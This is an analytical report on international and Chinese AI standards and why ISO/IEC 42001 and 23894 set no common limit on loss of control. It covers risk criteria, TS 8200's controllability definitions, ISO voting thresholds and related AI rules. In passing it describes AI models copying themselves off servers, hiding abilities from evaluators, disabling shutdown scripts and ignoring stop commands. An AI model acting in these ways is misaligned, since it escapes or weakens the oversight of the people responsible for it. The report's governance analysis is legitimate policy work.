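ISO/IEC 23894 is weaker than 42001 in that it contains guidance, so an organisation that ignores a recommendation has not broken a requirement. It is largely an AI supplement to ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from 2018. It gives no AI-specific guidance on three of the eight principles it takes from that standard.

Some of the remaining principles are relevant. Under the "dynamic" principle, ISO/IEC observe that some AI systems can adapt and optimise, "creating dynamic changes on their own". Under "continual improvement", they recommend that organisations consider previously unknown risks and keep up with new AI research. They also advise particular care in individual AI projects because some AI technologies may be unpredictable. This passage appears in the longer CEN-CENELEC sample.

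The organisation again sets its own limit. Its governing body decides how much risk to take overall, and managers identify, assess and treat the risks. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2025 comparison that the clause on risk criteria recommends considering how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep measurements consistent, and how to handle several risks at once. Each organisation decides for itself how to do these things.

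Some established ways of answering these questions are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a technique called risk-bearing capacity, which establishes how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A start-up worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, but its model could cost other people far more.

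### Three developers that set their own limits

A hypothetical developer, Northlake, trains one of the world's most capable models and wants to conform to 42001. Its managers decide to accept any risk with an expected cost to the company of less than $1 million a year. Their engineers estimate a chance of one in 1,000 per year that a model copies itself off the company's servers. The managers think this would cost Northlake $200 million in fines and lost customers. The expected cost is $200,000 a year, so the risk is acceptable under the managers' rule.

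Northlake also has to assess the consequences for societies, so it adds a few pages on them. The planning clauses do not specify how much this assessment should count in the decision. Once the designated managers sign their acceptance of the remaining risk, Northlake has met the requirements of these clauses.

A rival, Southbank, sets a much stricter limit of one in a million per year. Its engineers estimate the risk at one in 100,000, ten times the limit, and a manager releases the model before the designated managers have accepted the remaining risk. An auditor should record a nonconformity against Southbank, even though its estimated risk is a hundred times lower than Northlake's. The audit is useful for identifying a breach of Southbank's own procedure, but it does not compare the two companies' risks with a common limit.

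A third developer could have no catastrophic threshold. It would need some risk criteria, but these could cover only privacy, bias and service failures. An auditor might ask why the developer had overlooked the possibility of escape, especially if a law or a customer's contract mentioned it. 42001 requires organisations to determine which outside requirements are relevant to them. If no law or contract mentioned escape, the auditor would have trouble pointing to a specific requirement that the developer had broken.

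### The Oxford comparison of company frameworks and ISO standards

Several AI companies have published their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities that would make a company take extra precautions. Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They chose these five frameworks as among the most established, without judging their quality.

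The other side of the comparison consisted of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on including safety in standards, and the risk management standard for medical devices. The researchers largely set ISO/IEC 42001 aside because it is a management-system standard and not specifically about risk. They then went through the usual stages of risk management, from assigning responsibility and setting criteria to identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks.

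They found that the companies' frameworks often lacked:

- a definition of risk
- reasons for choosing a particular threshold
- an explanation of how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm
- a way to tell whether the same level means the same risk for, say, biological weapons and cyberattacks

The standards have other gaps. They give an organisation a procedure for identifying its own dangers instead of a list of them. The general standards have no explicit provision for reporting serious incidents. They also rarely include stress tests by outsiders, quick preliminary tests that trigger deeper ones, or precautions designed for frontier AI, such as releasing a model in stages.

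The comparison is qualitative and covers only published documents, so a company may do more internally than its framework shows. It follows the stages of the ISO process, which probably makes missing procedures easier to notice than missing dangers. The comparison still supports the idea that ISO/IEC 23894 lacks a loss-of-control limit partly because standards of its kind don't specify dangers.

A company that combined the two approaches would have to state a threshold and justify it, which would improve on either approach alone, but it would still choose the threshold itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk, although the harm also depends on circumstances outside the model.

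According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, severe, new and measurable, and if the harm would be sudden or impossible to repair. A rule like this could exclude a danger because nobody yet knows how to test for it, so an inability to measure could affect which risks a company names as well as whether it can set numerical limits for them.

### Does the date explain it?

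ISO/IEC published both standards in 2023 but started work on them earlier. It began work on 42001 in August 2020, and the standard reached the draft stage on 9 November 2022, three weeks before the launch of ChatGPT. The draft of 23894 dates from January 2022, and ISO/IEC published the final version in February 2023.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 as standards mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. A committee thinking of credit scoring and face recognition would naturally write about bias, privacy and transparency.

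The date can't be the full explanation, though. Researchers had been writing about AI escaping human control for years, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014. SC 42 could have mentioned the possibility, as TC260 later did, without waiting for a model that seemed capable of escaping control.

A published standard's content can also spread for years without changing. India adopted 42001 "without deviations" in July 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024). *Information technology* (2026), from the Slovenian standards institute SIST, is an edition of the European version and still contains the international text of 2023. If ISO keeps to its usual five-year review, 42001 and 23894 will both come up for review in 2028. At its current pace, TC260 would have published two more frameworks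 by then.

### Does the type of document explain it?

SC 42 based 42001 on the common structure of ISO's management-system standards, which share clause numbers, titles and much of their text so that a company can manage quality, information security and AI in similar ways. A fixed limit on self-copying models would not fit this structure, just as a maximum number of faulty bolts would not fit ISO's general standard on quality management.

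This is a convincing reason for the lack of a number but a weaker one for not naming the danger, because ISO/IEC named another global danger in 42001. Clause 4.1 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. ISO added the same requirement to its other management-system standards in 2024.

Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which matches 42001 to a catalogue of security controls, calls the climate requirement irrelevant to cybersecurity and politically motivated. But the requirement is in the standard, and a similar sentence could require organisations to determine whether loss of control is relevant. The dentist would quickly answer no, while a frontier developer would have to write down a reason for its answer.

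International consensus standards can include numerical targets. IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems, sets them for dangerous failures. It is meant to make particular safety functions reliable, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help any organisation manage any use of AI.

### TS 8200, where SC 42 does mention loss of control

Four months after 42001, the same subcommittee published ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Chinese experts led the writing, according to SESEC.

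TS 8200 defines a "safe state" as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or "loss of control". An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. Possible causes include interrupted communication, limited resources and security problems.

To be controllable, a system has to show its state to a controller and carry out the instructions it accepts from that controller. Two of the behaviours that TC260 reported in 2026 would violate these conditions: hiding abilities from evaluators, which conceals the model's true state, and disabling a shutdown script, which is a failure to carry out an instruction.

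The fit is imperfect because TS 8200 is mainly about engineering. Its definition of an out-of-control state covers a system that *cannot* follow an instruction, such as a delivery robot that has lost its radio signal. It is doubtful whether the definition also covers a model that receives the command and could obey it but carries on working. ISO/IEC also suggest that a system that fails to change state can return to its original state, for example through a reset, and try again. This would work better for the robot than for a model that had interfered with the reset.

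TC260's frameworks call for AI to remain under human control, but in TS 8200 the controller can be an authorised human or "another external agent", which might be another machine. An AI system that a second AI system could reliably switch off would therefore count as controllable, even if no person understood either system.

The document has clauses on requirements, levels of controllability and testing, so it comes closer to measuring control than 42001 or 23894. But the free sample contains no pass mark. ISO/IEC say that control should ideally pass from the system to a person or another agent within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity, and the sample doesn't put numbers on those limits. A two-second handover might be reasonable for a chatbot but far too long for a car. ISO/IEC also concede that developers can't determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model in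 advance, so it may always have states that nobody has identified. Testing the known states wouldn't show whether the system can be controlled in the others.

TS 8200 is useful evidence about the two explanations. ISO/IEC began work on it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so an early start did not prevent SC 42 from mentioning loss of control. The subject of the document made the difference. TS 8200 notes that "control" has another meaning in 23894, where the word appears in passages about company management and refers to an organisation's ability to restrict activities that it regards as sources of risk.

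### Later work in SC 42

SC 42's other recent documents also mostly leave decisions to the organisation. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes the level of automation among its risk factors and offers guidance on deriving acceptance criteria, but engineers have to work out the criteria for their own system. ISO/IEC 42005 covers AI impact assessments, and NIST's mapping of its draft lists clauses on allocating responsibilities, approving the assessment and reviewing it later.

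TS 25568, the planned specification on the risks of generative AI, will be a better test of these explanations because it is recent and is about risk. If the published version names loss of control, the older standards' age and purpose will look like good explanations for why they don't. If it also omits loss of control, age and purpose won't be enough to explain the omission, and the committee's procedure or its members' priorities will be more likely causes.

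| Document | Names the risk | Draws a red line | Makes it measurable | Makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Not in the planning clauses; safety and changing behaviour come closest | No: the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable | No common limit: each organisation sets its own criteria | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 23894, February 2023 | Not in the sampled clauses; level of automation comes closest | No: the governing body decides how much risk to take | No common limit: guidance on choosing criteria | No: guidance only |
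| ISO/IEC TS 8200, April 2024 | Yes, in the definition of a safe state | In part: classes an out-of-control state as unsafe, with no general ban in the sample | In part: clauses on levels and tests, with no pass mark in the sample | No, unless a law or contract requires it |

### Can a general standard absorb a new risk?

Defenders of general standards can argue that none of this needs fixing. Under 42001, an organisation must keep improving its management system and add its own controls if those in Annex A are not enough. A company that read about models resisting shutdown in 2026 could add the risk to its register the same day, without waiting for dozens of countries to agree on an amendment.

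The standard could bring TC260's warnings into a company's risk assessment. Its list of external issues that an organisation may need to consider includes regulators' policies and guidelines that affect how the law is interpreted or enforced. Given the CAC's role in Framework 3.0, a Chinese developer could reasonably count the framework among these and then assess loss of control under the international standard, even though the standard doesn't mention that risk.

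Users also value the flexibility. The AI Standards Hub, a British project, has collected organisations' views on 42001. These organisations think that controls should reflect how much risk an organisation is willing to take, and should adapt as AI risks evolve. They also think that some AI systems need no controls, and that controls should be proportionate so that they do not stifle innovation. A fixed limit could also go out of date long before the next review.

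Critics reply that allowing an organisation to consider a risk is much weaker than requiring it to. Ziosi and colleagues admire the standards' thoroughness and recommend building on them, but find them too abstract for frontier AI. Their paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also criticises the common practice of judging a new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. If every company compares its model with its competitors' latest ones, each addition can look small while the total risk keeps rising. A company could use this method under 42001, which lets it choose its own criteria.

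The defenders are right that a company can manage loss of control under these standards if it wants to, but their argument is weakest for a company that doesn't want to. Strict criteria might delay its next model by months, while most of the harm from an escape would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in where it sets the limit. A sentence like the one on climate change would at least make such a company explain itself, and SC 42 could add it without solving the much harder problem of choosing a numerical limit.

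## Whether consensus voting removes catastrophic limits

Under ISO/IEC rules, just over a quarter of the countries voting on an international standard can block it. A minority of that size could have kept a limit on runaway AI out of ISO/IEC 42001 or 23894, but the voting rule alone doesn't show that this happened. Countries vote on whole documents after doing most of their bargaining, so a limit may have been dropped before the vote or never proposed. TC260 faces fewer of these obstacles because a regulator helps decide what its frameworks cover, but it hasn't set a measurable limit either.

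### From proposal to publication

The current procedure is in the *Directives, Part 1* from ISO/IEC (2026), in force since 5 October 2026. SC 42 approved 42001 and 23894 under earlier editions, which had the same approval thresholds. ISO (2026) sent its members a list of the twenty most significant changes in the new edition, and the list includes no change to the thresholds.

An international standard normally goes through five stages:

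1. Someone proposes a project. This can be a national body, a committee or its secretariat, certain outside organisations, or the central management of ISO or IEC. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree. (Participating members are countries that have undertaken to work actively in the committee.) At least five of them must also nominate experts, or four in a small committee.
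2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. National bodies comment on the draft, usually for eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. New drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have twelve weeks to vote on the resulting text.
5. They vote again on a final text, for six weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the earlier draft passed and needs no technical changes.

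To pass either vote, a text needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions don't count, and neither does a negative vote without technical comments. If a text fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a technical specification or cancel the project.

The third stage has no fixed threshold. The chair decides whether an objection comes from an important part of those concerned and whether they have sustained it. If so, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but ISO/IEC say sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". The leaders can record the objection and carry on, and the objectors can appeal. On paper, one country cannot remove a clause just by sustaining an objection to it.

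### What nine countries can do

SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to an archived ISO web page. If 33 participating members vote on a text and nobody else does, the text passes with eight negative votes (24.2%) and fails with nine (27.3%). The two-thirds condition alone would allow eleven, so the one-quarter limit on negative votes is the stricter condition here.

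Suppose the text limits how often an AI system may ignore a command to stop, and each country votes for any limit no stricter than the strictest it would accept. If the 33 countries are ranked from least to most willing to accept a strict limit, the strictest limit that can pass is the strictest one the ninth country would accept. At most eight countries would vote against that limit, but at least nine would vote against anything stricter, which would fail. Under a simple majority, the strictest limit that could pass would be the strictest one the seventeenth country would accept, because 16 opponents could not block it.

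For example, six countries might reject any numerical limit, ten might accept nothing stricter than one ignored command in 100, and the other 17 might accept a limit as strict as one in 10,000. The strict limit would get 17 votes to 16, enough for a simple majority but far too few for an international standard. The loose limit would pass by 27 votes to 6, so the voting rule would have made the limit a hundred times weaker without removing it.

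Voting would remove a limit altogether only if at least nine countries rejected every version of it, however loose, which is a demanding condition. If voting is why ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 contain no common limit, either enough countries opposed even a token limit to defeat it, or its supporters gave up early.

The threshold also depends on the type of document:

| Type of document | Votes needed to publish it | Negative votes it can survive out of 33 | Country that decides how strict the limit can be |
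|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 8 | Ninth least willing |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of participating members in favour | 11 | Twelfth least willing |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority of participating members | 16 | Seventeenth least willing |

A publicly available specification is a document that a committee can issue quickly to meet an urgent market need. It lasts at most six years but may contain requirements, so 17 of the 33 countries could use one to publish a limit on ignored stop commands over the objections of the other 16. Technical reports also need only a simple majority, but they cannot contain requirements or recommendations. SC 42's planned document on the risks of generative AI, TS 25568, is a technical specification, so 22 votes would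 be enough.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation simplifies how real committees work by assuming that countries disagree only about how strict the limit should be, vote sincerely, and never abstain or bargain.

A country cannot vote against a single clause, because ISO/IEC do not allow a national body to vote yes on condition that the committee changes something. A country that dislikes one sentence in a 51-page standard has to accept it or vote against the whole standard. If twelve countries dislike a limit but five of them want the rest of the standard enough to vote for it, only seven vote against the standard and the limit stays in.

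Countries with unrelated objections can also defeat a text together, for example if four reject the limit and five dislike a clause on training data. The committee would then look for something to change, and the limit might be the easiest thing to drop. Even after a successful vote, the committee could drop the limit to satisfy just four opponents, since ISO/IEC tell committees to make every attempt to resolve negative votes.

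Abstentions make it easier to block a text. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain if they lack experts on a subject or cannot agree on a national position, and such abstentions seem quite likely for a text on AI that escapes human control. If six of the 33 countries abstain, seven negative votes out of 27 (25.9%) are enough to defeat the text. Votes from national bodies outside the committee can make blocking harder. If eleven of them vote in favour, the text could survive eleven negative votes from participating members instead of eight.

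Countries may also vote as a bloc. AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, described complaints from American standards organisations that European countries increasingly did so in ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote regardless of size. The organisations wanted a fundamental change to the voting system. In the example above, a bloc of nine could stop any text. However, AICGS reported the complaints without a count of votes, and a bloc could push for a safety limit as easily as against one.

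Finally, delegations can trade concessions. One country might accept a limit on ignored stop commands if another drops its objection to a clause on data quality. A country that cares a lot about loss of control could then get a limit that most others don't care about, which the ranking of 33 countries would not predict.

### What a rejected clause would look like

If a country proposed a loss-of-control limit and others rejected it, the procedure should have left a record. The secretariat has to compile the comments on every committee draft and, after the enquiry vote, report the result with the text of each comment and its own observations. These reports go to the national bodies rather than the public, but many delegates would have seen a comment such as "delete the shutdown limit" and the committee's reply.

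Until someone produces such a comment, the claim that voting removed a catastrophic limit from 42001 or 23894 is a hypothesis based on what the rules permit. The same files would count against the claim if several years of comments on both drafts never mention AI escaping control, because voters would have had no such limit to remove.

TS 8200, SC 42's specification on controllability, is evidence that the committee is not broadly averse to the subject of loss of control. The specification mentions loss of control in its definition of a safe state, and it needed two-thirds of the votes to be published, so most of the committee was evidently willing to accept the phrase. A numerical limit that a company could fail to meet might have been harder to pass.

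### What research on standards committees predicts

Economists who study consensus have mostly looked at delay. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee as a war of attrition between two companies. Each company proposes a technology whose quality only it knows. Both must agree, and neither can pay the other or compromise, so they hold out until one concedes. The winner benefits more than the loser, perhaps because its product is ready to ship.

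Farrell and Simcoe call this difference the vested interest, *v*. It is the winner's share of the benefit minus the loser's, divided by the loser's. A company whose proposal has quality *q* concedes at time

*t*(*q*) = (*v* / *r*) × [ln *μ* − ln *K*(*q*)]

where *r* is the rate at which the companies discount the future, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as *q*. Doubling the vested interest doubles the wait. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 10% a year. A company with a middling proposal (*q* = 0.5) holds out for about 17 months if winning is worth 50% more than losing, and for nearly three years if winning is worth twice as much.

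The better proposal wins in this model, because its owner has more to gain by waiting. But the delay can do so much harm that both companies would have been better off tossing a coin. Farrell and Simcoe therefore consider letting a neutral participant break the deadlock after a while.

In the model, both companies prefer either proposal to having no standard. That is reasonable for a dispute about the shape of a plug, but an opponent of a catastrophic limit may want no limit at all and would therefore benefit from delay. Supporters of the limit are in a weaker position if they also want the rest of the standard, particularly under the 2026 rules. ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months for international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 took 40 months from the start of work to publication, so a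 long argument over one clause could put a similar project at risk. The limit's supporters might drop it without a vote to save the rest of the standard. This seems the most plausible way for consensus to remove a limit.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) provides evidence that conflict slows committees down. It studies the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Simcoe measured commercial conflict by each group's "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of participants on its mailing list with a .com or .net address.

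Commercially important standards might take longer simply because they are technically harder, so Simcoe compared them with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working groups, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the development of a standard. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, enough to add nearly eight months.

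Standards took an average of 774 days, and unendorsed documents took 595. Some of that gap may come from other differences between them, but it makes sense that people agree faster when nobody has to comply. TC260's frameworks are like the unendorsed documents in that companies don't have to comply with them, so Alibaba and Huawei have little reason to oppose a warning about runaway AI.

Simcoe's data are less informative about deletion. About 40% of the drafts in the sample had expired or were still unpublished when the data ended, so whole proposals do fail. But Simcoe tracked drafts rather than clauses, so the data would not show whether a working group had cut a limit in a draft's second revision. Internet standards are also mostly about compatibility, which everybody wants in some form.

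*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises a study by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli of who gets their way in ISO and IEC. Because the two bodies have to keep only minimal records, Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 companies in several countries and industries and conducted over 200 interviews. They found frequent conflicts of interest, especially between Americans and Europeans, but little involvement by states.

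Companies did well if their national organisations told them early what was on the international agenda and then presented a single position. European organisations were good at this for manufactured products, and European interests tended to win in ISO and IEC. American organisations were better at it in financial reporting, where American interests tended to win. A country's economic power did not decide the outcome. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the chapter on ISO and IEC, adds that the procedures favour countries that get involved early and face no opposition at home.

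This research predates SC 42 and most of China's present influence in it, and its surveys record what companies think happened. If its findings still hold, a loss-of-control limit would have needed a well-organised sponsor years before the final vote. ISO/IEC do not allow technical changes to a final text, so the limit could not have been added at that vote.

### A limit that nobody proposes

A national body can easily raise loss of control in SC 42 by suggesting a clause in its comments on a draft, and the committee has to respond. Getting a new standard started is harder. The proposer has to win the ballot, find enough experts, and explain how the project fits the committee's business plan, or why it cannot. For technologies that are too immature for a standard, a committee can open a preliminary project, which ISO or IEC cancels if it produces no proposal within 24 months.

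Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium-sized or large company that uses standards spends $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it joins, including staff and travel. A company with a product at stake has a good reason to spend that money. The benefit of preventing a runaway AI would be spread over everyone, so hardly anyone budgets for sending experts to argue for it. Farrell and Simcoe warn that this free-rider problem gives companies with vested interests too large a presence. Frontier AI developers know the most about models that resist shutdown, but they would also lose the most from a strict limit.

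China is not an obvious sponsor of loss-of-control limits in SC 42, despite what TC260 has written. SC 42 started work on 42001 in 2020, four years before TC260's first framework. The Chinese experts in SC 42 also work through a different committee with other priorities. According to SESEC, that committee's main guiding document comes from the industry ministry, which wants AI standards to be driven by innovation, focused on applications and closely aligned with industry. The ministry set a target of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and participation in at least 20 international ones. The committee's priorities in 2025 included benchmarks for computing power, protocols for AI agents and a grading scheme for smart devices.

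China's warnings about loss of control over AI come from a committee under the internet regulator, while its proposals to SC 42 come from a different committee, which follows an industrial plan. China can therefore warn about the risk at home and not raise it in SC 42 without anyone involved being inconsistent.

The agenda explanation fits the evidence better than the voting explanation, partly because it requires only that delegates cared more about other subjects. That is easy to believe of a committee that was writing about AI management in 2020. The voting explanation requires that someone proposed a limit, that others organised against it, and that the proposer backed down. The two explanations can also combine, because a delegate who expects nine countries to object to a limit may decide not to propose one.

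### How TC260 produces a framework

TC260's frameworks start with the regulator, the CAC. According to the CAC's announcement of Framework 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC guided the work and CNCERT organised it. CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks, is under the CAC, as is TC260. It brought together specialist AI organisations, research institutes and companies to write the text, which TC260 then issued as a technical document. For Framework 3.0, TC260 itself organised a similar group, according to the preface.

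The participants played a substantive role. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 framework a cross-organisational effort by many of China's leading experts on AI policy, evaluation and standards. Geopolitechs describes the first framework as the result of a consensus-driven process that TC260 designed to make the text practical and acceptable to industry. The organisers seek this kind of consensus, but it does not give companies a right to vote. Neither the CAC's announcement nor the preface to Framework 3.0 mentions a vote.

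A list of contributors cannot show who made the final decisions. Alibaba might have written the passage on circuit breakers, tried to have it removed, or never discussed it. But if the companies and the CAC disagreed, it is hard to imagine nine companies outvoting their regulator.

National standards involve much more procedure than TC260's technical documents. For a recommended standard (GB/T), SAC first has to approve the project. The drafters then publish a text for comment, normally for at least 60 days, and the committee votes on the revised version before SAC issues it. The finished draft is usually due 18 months after the project is approved. For a mandatory standard (GB), the deadline is 24 months, government departments lead the drafting, and the State Council issues the standard or authorises someone else to do so. TC260 can issue a technical document without any of these steps,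 and it published three editions of its framework in 24 months.

The committee vote on a Chinese national standard is similar to the ISO/IEC vote. Under China's 2017 rules for national technical committees, at least three-quarters of the members must take part, two-thirds of those voting must be in favour and no more than a quarter may be against. If 33 members of TC260 voted on a GB/T with a loss-of-control limit, nine could defeat it, as in SC 42. But TC260's voters are Chinese experts on a committee under the CAC, and they would probably think hard before defeating a text that the CAC wanted. The difference between Chinese direction and international consensus therefore comes much more from who sits on the committee than from how votes are counted.

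The frameworks also have a deadline. TC260 has released each one during China's annual cybersecurity week in September, so a dispute in August cannot last three years. Farrell and Simcoe discuss a similar arrangement, in which a government agency must choose by a set date but accepts the industry's own agreement if the industry reaches one in time. Unlike the CAC, the agency in their model has no preference of its own.

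Despite this speed, none of the three versions of TC260's frameworks contains a measurable limit. The frameworks don't have to pass the kind of vote SC 42 requires, which suggests that the quarter rule isn't the main obstacle to a number. Perhaps the CAC doesn't want one, or nobody knows which number to choose. Under a different voting rule, SC 42 might well have adopted a sentence about loss of control but still no measurable limit.

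### Xi's call for human control

Framework 3.0 looks like a clear case of direction from the top. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times reports. Two months later, TC260 ended principle 1.5 of the framework with the same demand. Xi had also asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the framework's three categories.

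TC260's loss-of-control scenario dates from September 2024, 22 months before Xi's speech, and its derivative category and fifth principle date from September 2025. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including a scenario of "AI breaking loose". Xi's speech therefore cannot be the source of any of this. Ideas from the CAC's experts may instead have influenced the speech.

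In its ethical norms of September 2021, a committee under China's science ministry had already called for AI to remain always under human control. The phrase is standard in Chinese AI policy, so its use by both Xi and TC260 is weak evidence that TC260 copied it from him.

Xi's speech probably also made the sentence harder to remove, because a company on the drafting team can hardly argue for deleting it once the president has said that AI must always remain under human control. The speech may have encouraged TC260 to extend the demand to all AI, although the 2025 principle had already come close to doing so.

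Political direction of this kind is good at getting a general principle into a standard. A leader can say "always under human control" in a speech, but is unlikely to specify the number of shutdown tests or an acceptable failure rate. Someone more junior has to set those numbers, and may be reluctant to propose a failure rate above zero because it would qualify the president's "always".

### How different the two systems are

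ISO's members include government agencies as well as private organisations such as ANSI. The participating members of ISO/TC 154, a committee on data for trade and administration, include state standards agencies from China, South Korea and Russia. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, lists SC 42 among its participating memberships in *Participation in international standardisation*. A government that wanted a loss-of-control limit could therefore instruct its agency to propose one.

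That is in some tension with Büthe and Mattli's finding that states play little role in ISO and IEC. They were describing how companies and standards bodies behaved up to 2011, mostly in disputes over manufactured products. A state agency can hold a country's vote and still leave the decisions to industry experts. It is less certain that governments play such a small role when the subject is AI and national security.

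ISO can also add a subject centrally, as it did with climate change, without waiting for SC 42 to decide that climate was an important AI risk. Doing the same for loss of control would differ only in degree from how the CAC adds a subject, since ISO's management would need broad support from its members, while the CAC needs support only from its superiors.

The overlap is greatest in the work on generative AI. While SC 42 works on TS 25568, China's mirror committee is considering a national standard on the same subject. SESEC found that the Chinese proposal's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text and have borrowed its structure. They expect to change the technical content substantially to suit Chinese conditions. Many Chinese experts want to publish the national standard first, to gain an advantage in shaping their domestic industry.

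The two texts will allow an unusually fair comparison because they share a subject, a structure and some authors. If only the Chinese text limits loss of control, the likely causes will be the different committees and their procedures. If neither text does, it will be much harder to attribute the lack of limits to SC 42's voting rule.

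## Other AI rules that name loss of control

Experts appointed by the European Commission, legislators in California and several leading AI companies have all named loss of control, or behaviour that could lead to it, in their rules for AI. Companies wrote some of these rules without a regulator directing the text, so a document can name the risk without the kind of direction TC260 receives. Very few of the rules quantify a warning sign. The clearest numbers come from individual companies, and they measure how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether people can still stop a model.

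### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". The Act describes these duties only briefly, so the Commission convened experts to write a code explaining how companies could fulfil them. The resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models in a chapter on safety and security.

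The chairs and vice-chairs say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they are independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead nine months of drafting. One of them was Marta Ziosi, who is first author on the Oxford comparison between company frameworks and ISO standards. Outsiders commented through a survey, working groups and workshops for AI companies, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had no vote on the wording, and the Commission later endorsed the result. The procedure is closer to TC260's than to SC 42's, because a public authority brought experts together, companies contributed, and a small group wrote the final text.

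Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues use "loss of control" in its ordinary sense, to mean people losing reliable control of a model.

The Code sets no common limit, but requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers for its models based on what they can do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company decides in advance which tiers are acceptable, then assesses and mitigates the risk until the model is within them. One company might set its tier at completing half of 40 self-copying tasks, and another at completing 90% of a different and easier set. Both tiers would be measurable, but they wouldn't show which company was more cautious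 because the tasks differ.

The Code is still much stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, because a signatory that left loss of control out of its assessment would plainly break the Code. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. But the Act's duties are legally binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### CEN and CENELEC

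The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have addressed loss of control as a separate subject. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards that the European Commission requested for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or control medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national delegations, describes the same scope. The most capable general-purpose models come under the Code instead.

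JTC 21 may still address loss of control indirectly, through human oversight. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A standard could specify how quickly and reliably the button has to work. That would be more useful for a surgical robot than for a model that interferes with the button.

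The committee also has little time to take up new subjects. In September 2025, the board that oversees its work made a decision about proposals for new projects, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) presents as a way to support work on the standards for the Act. The following month, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

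One result is EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company organises its work. If it doesn't mention loss of control, consensus is a poor explanation for the omission, because the Commission had asked for something else.

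### California's SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. An ordinary bill needs a majority of the members of each house (41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate) and then the governor's signature. The governor can block a bill, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

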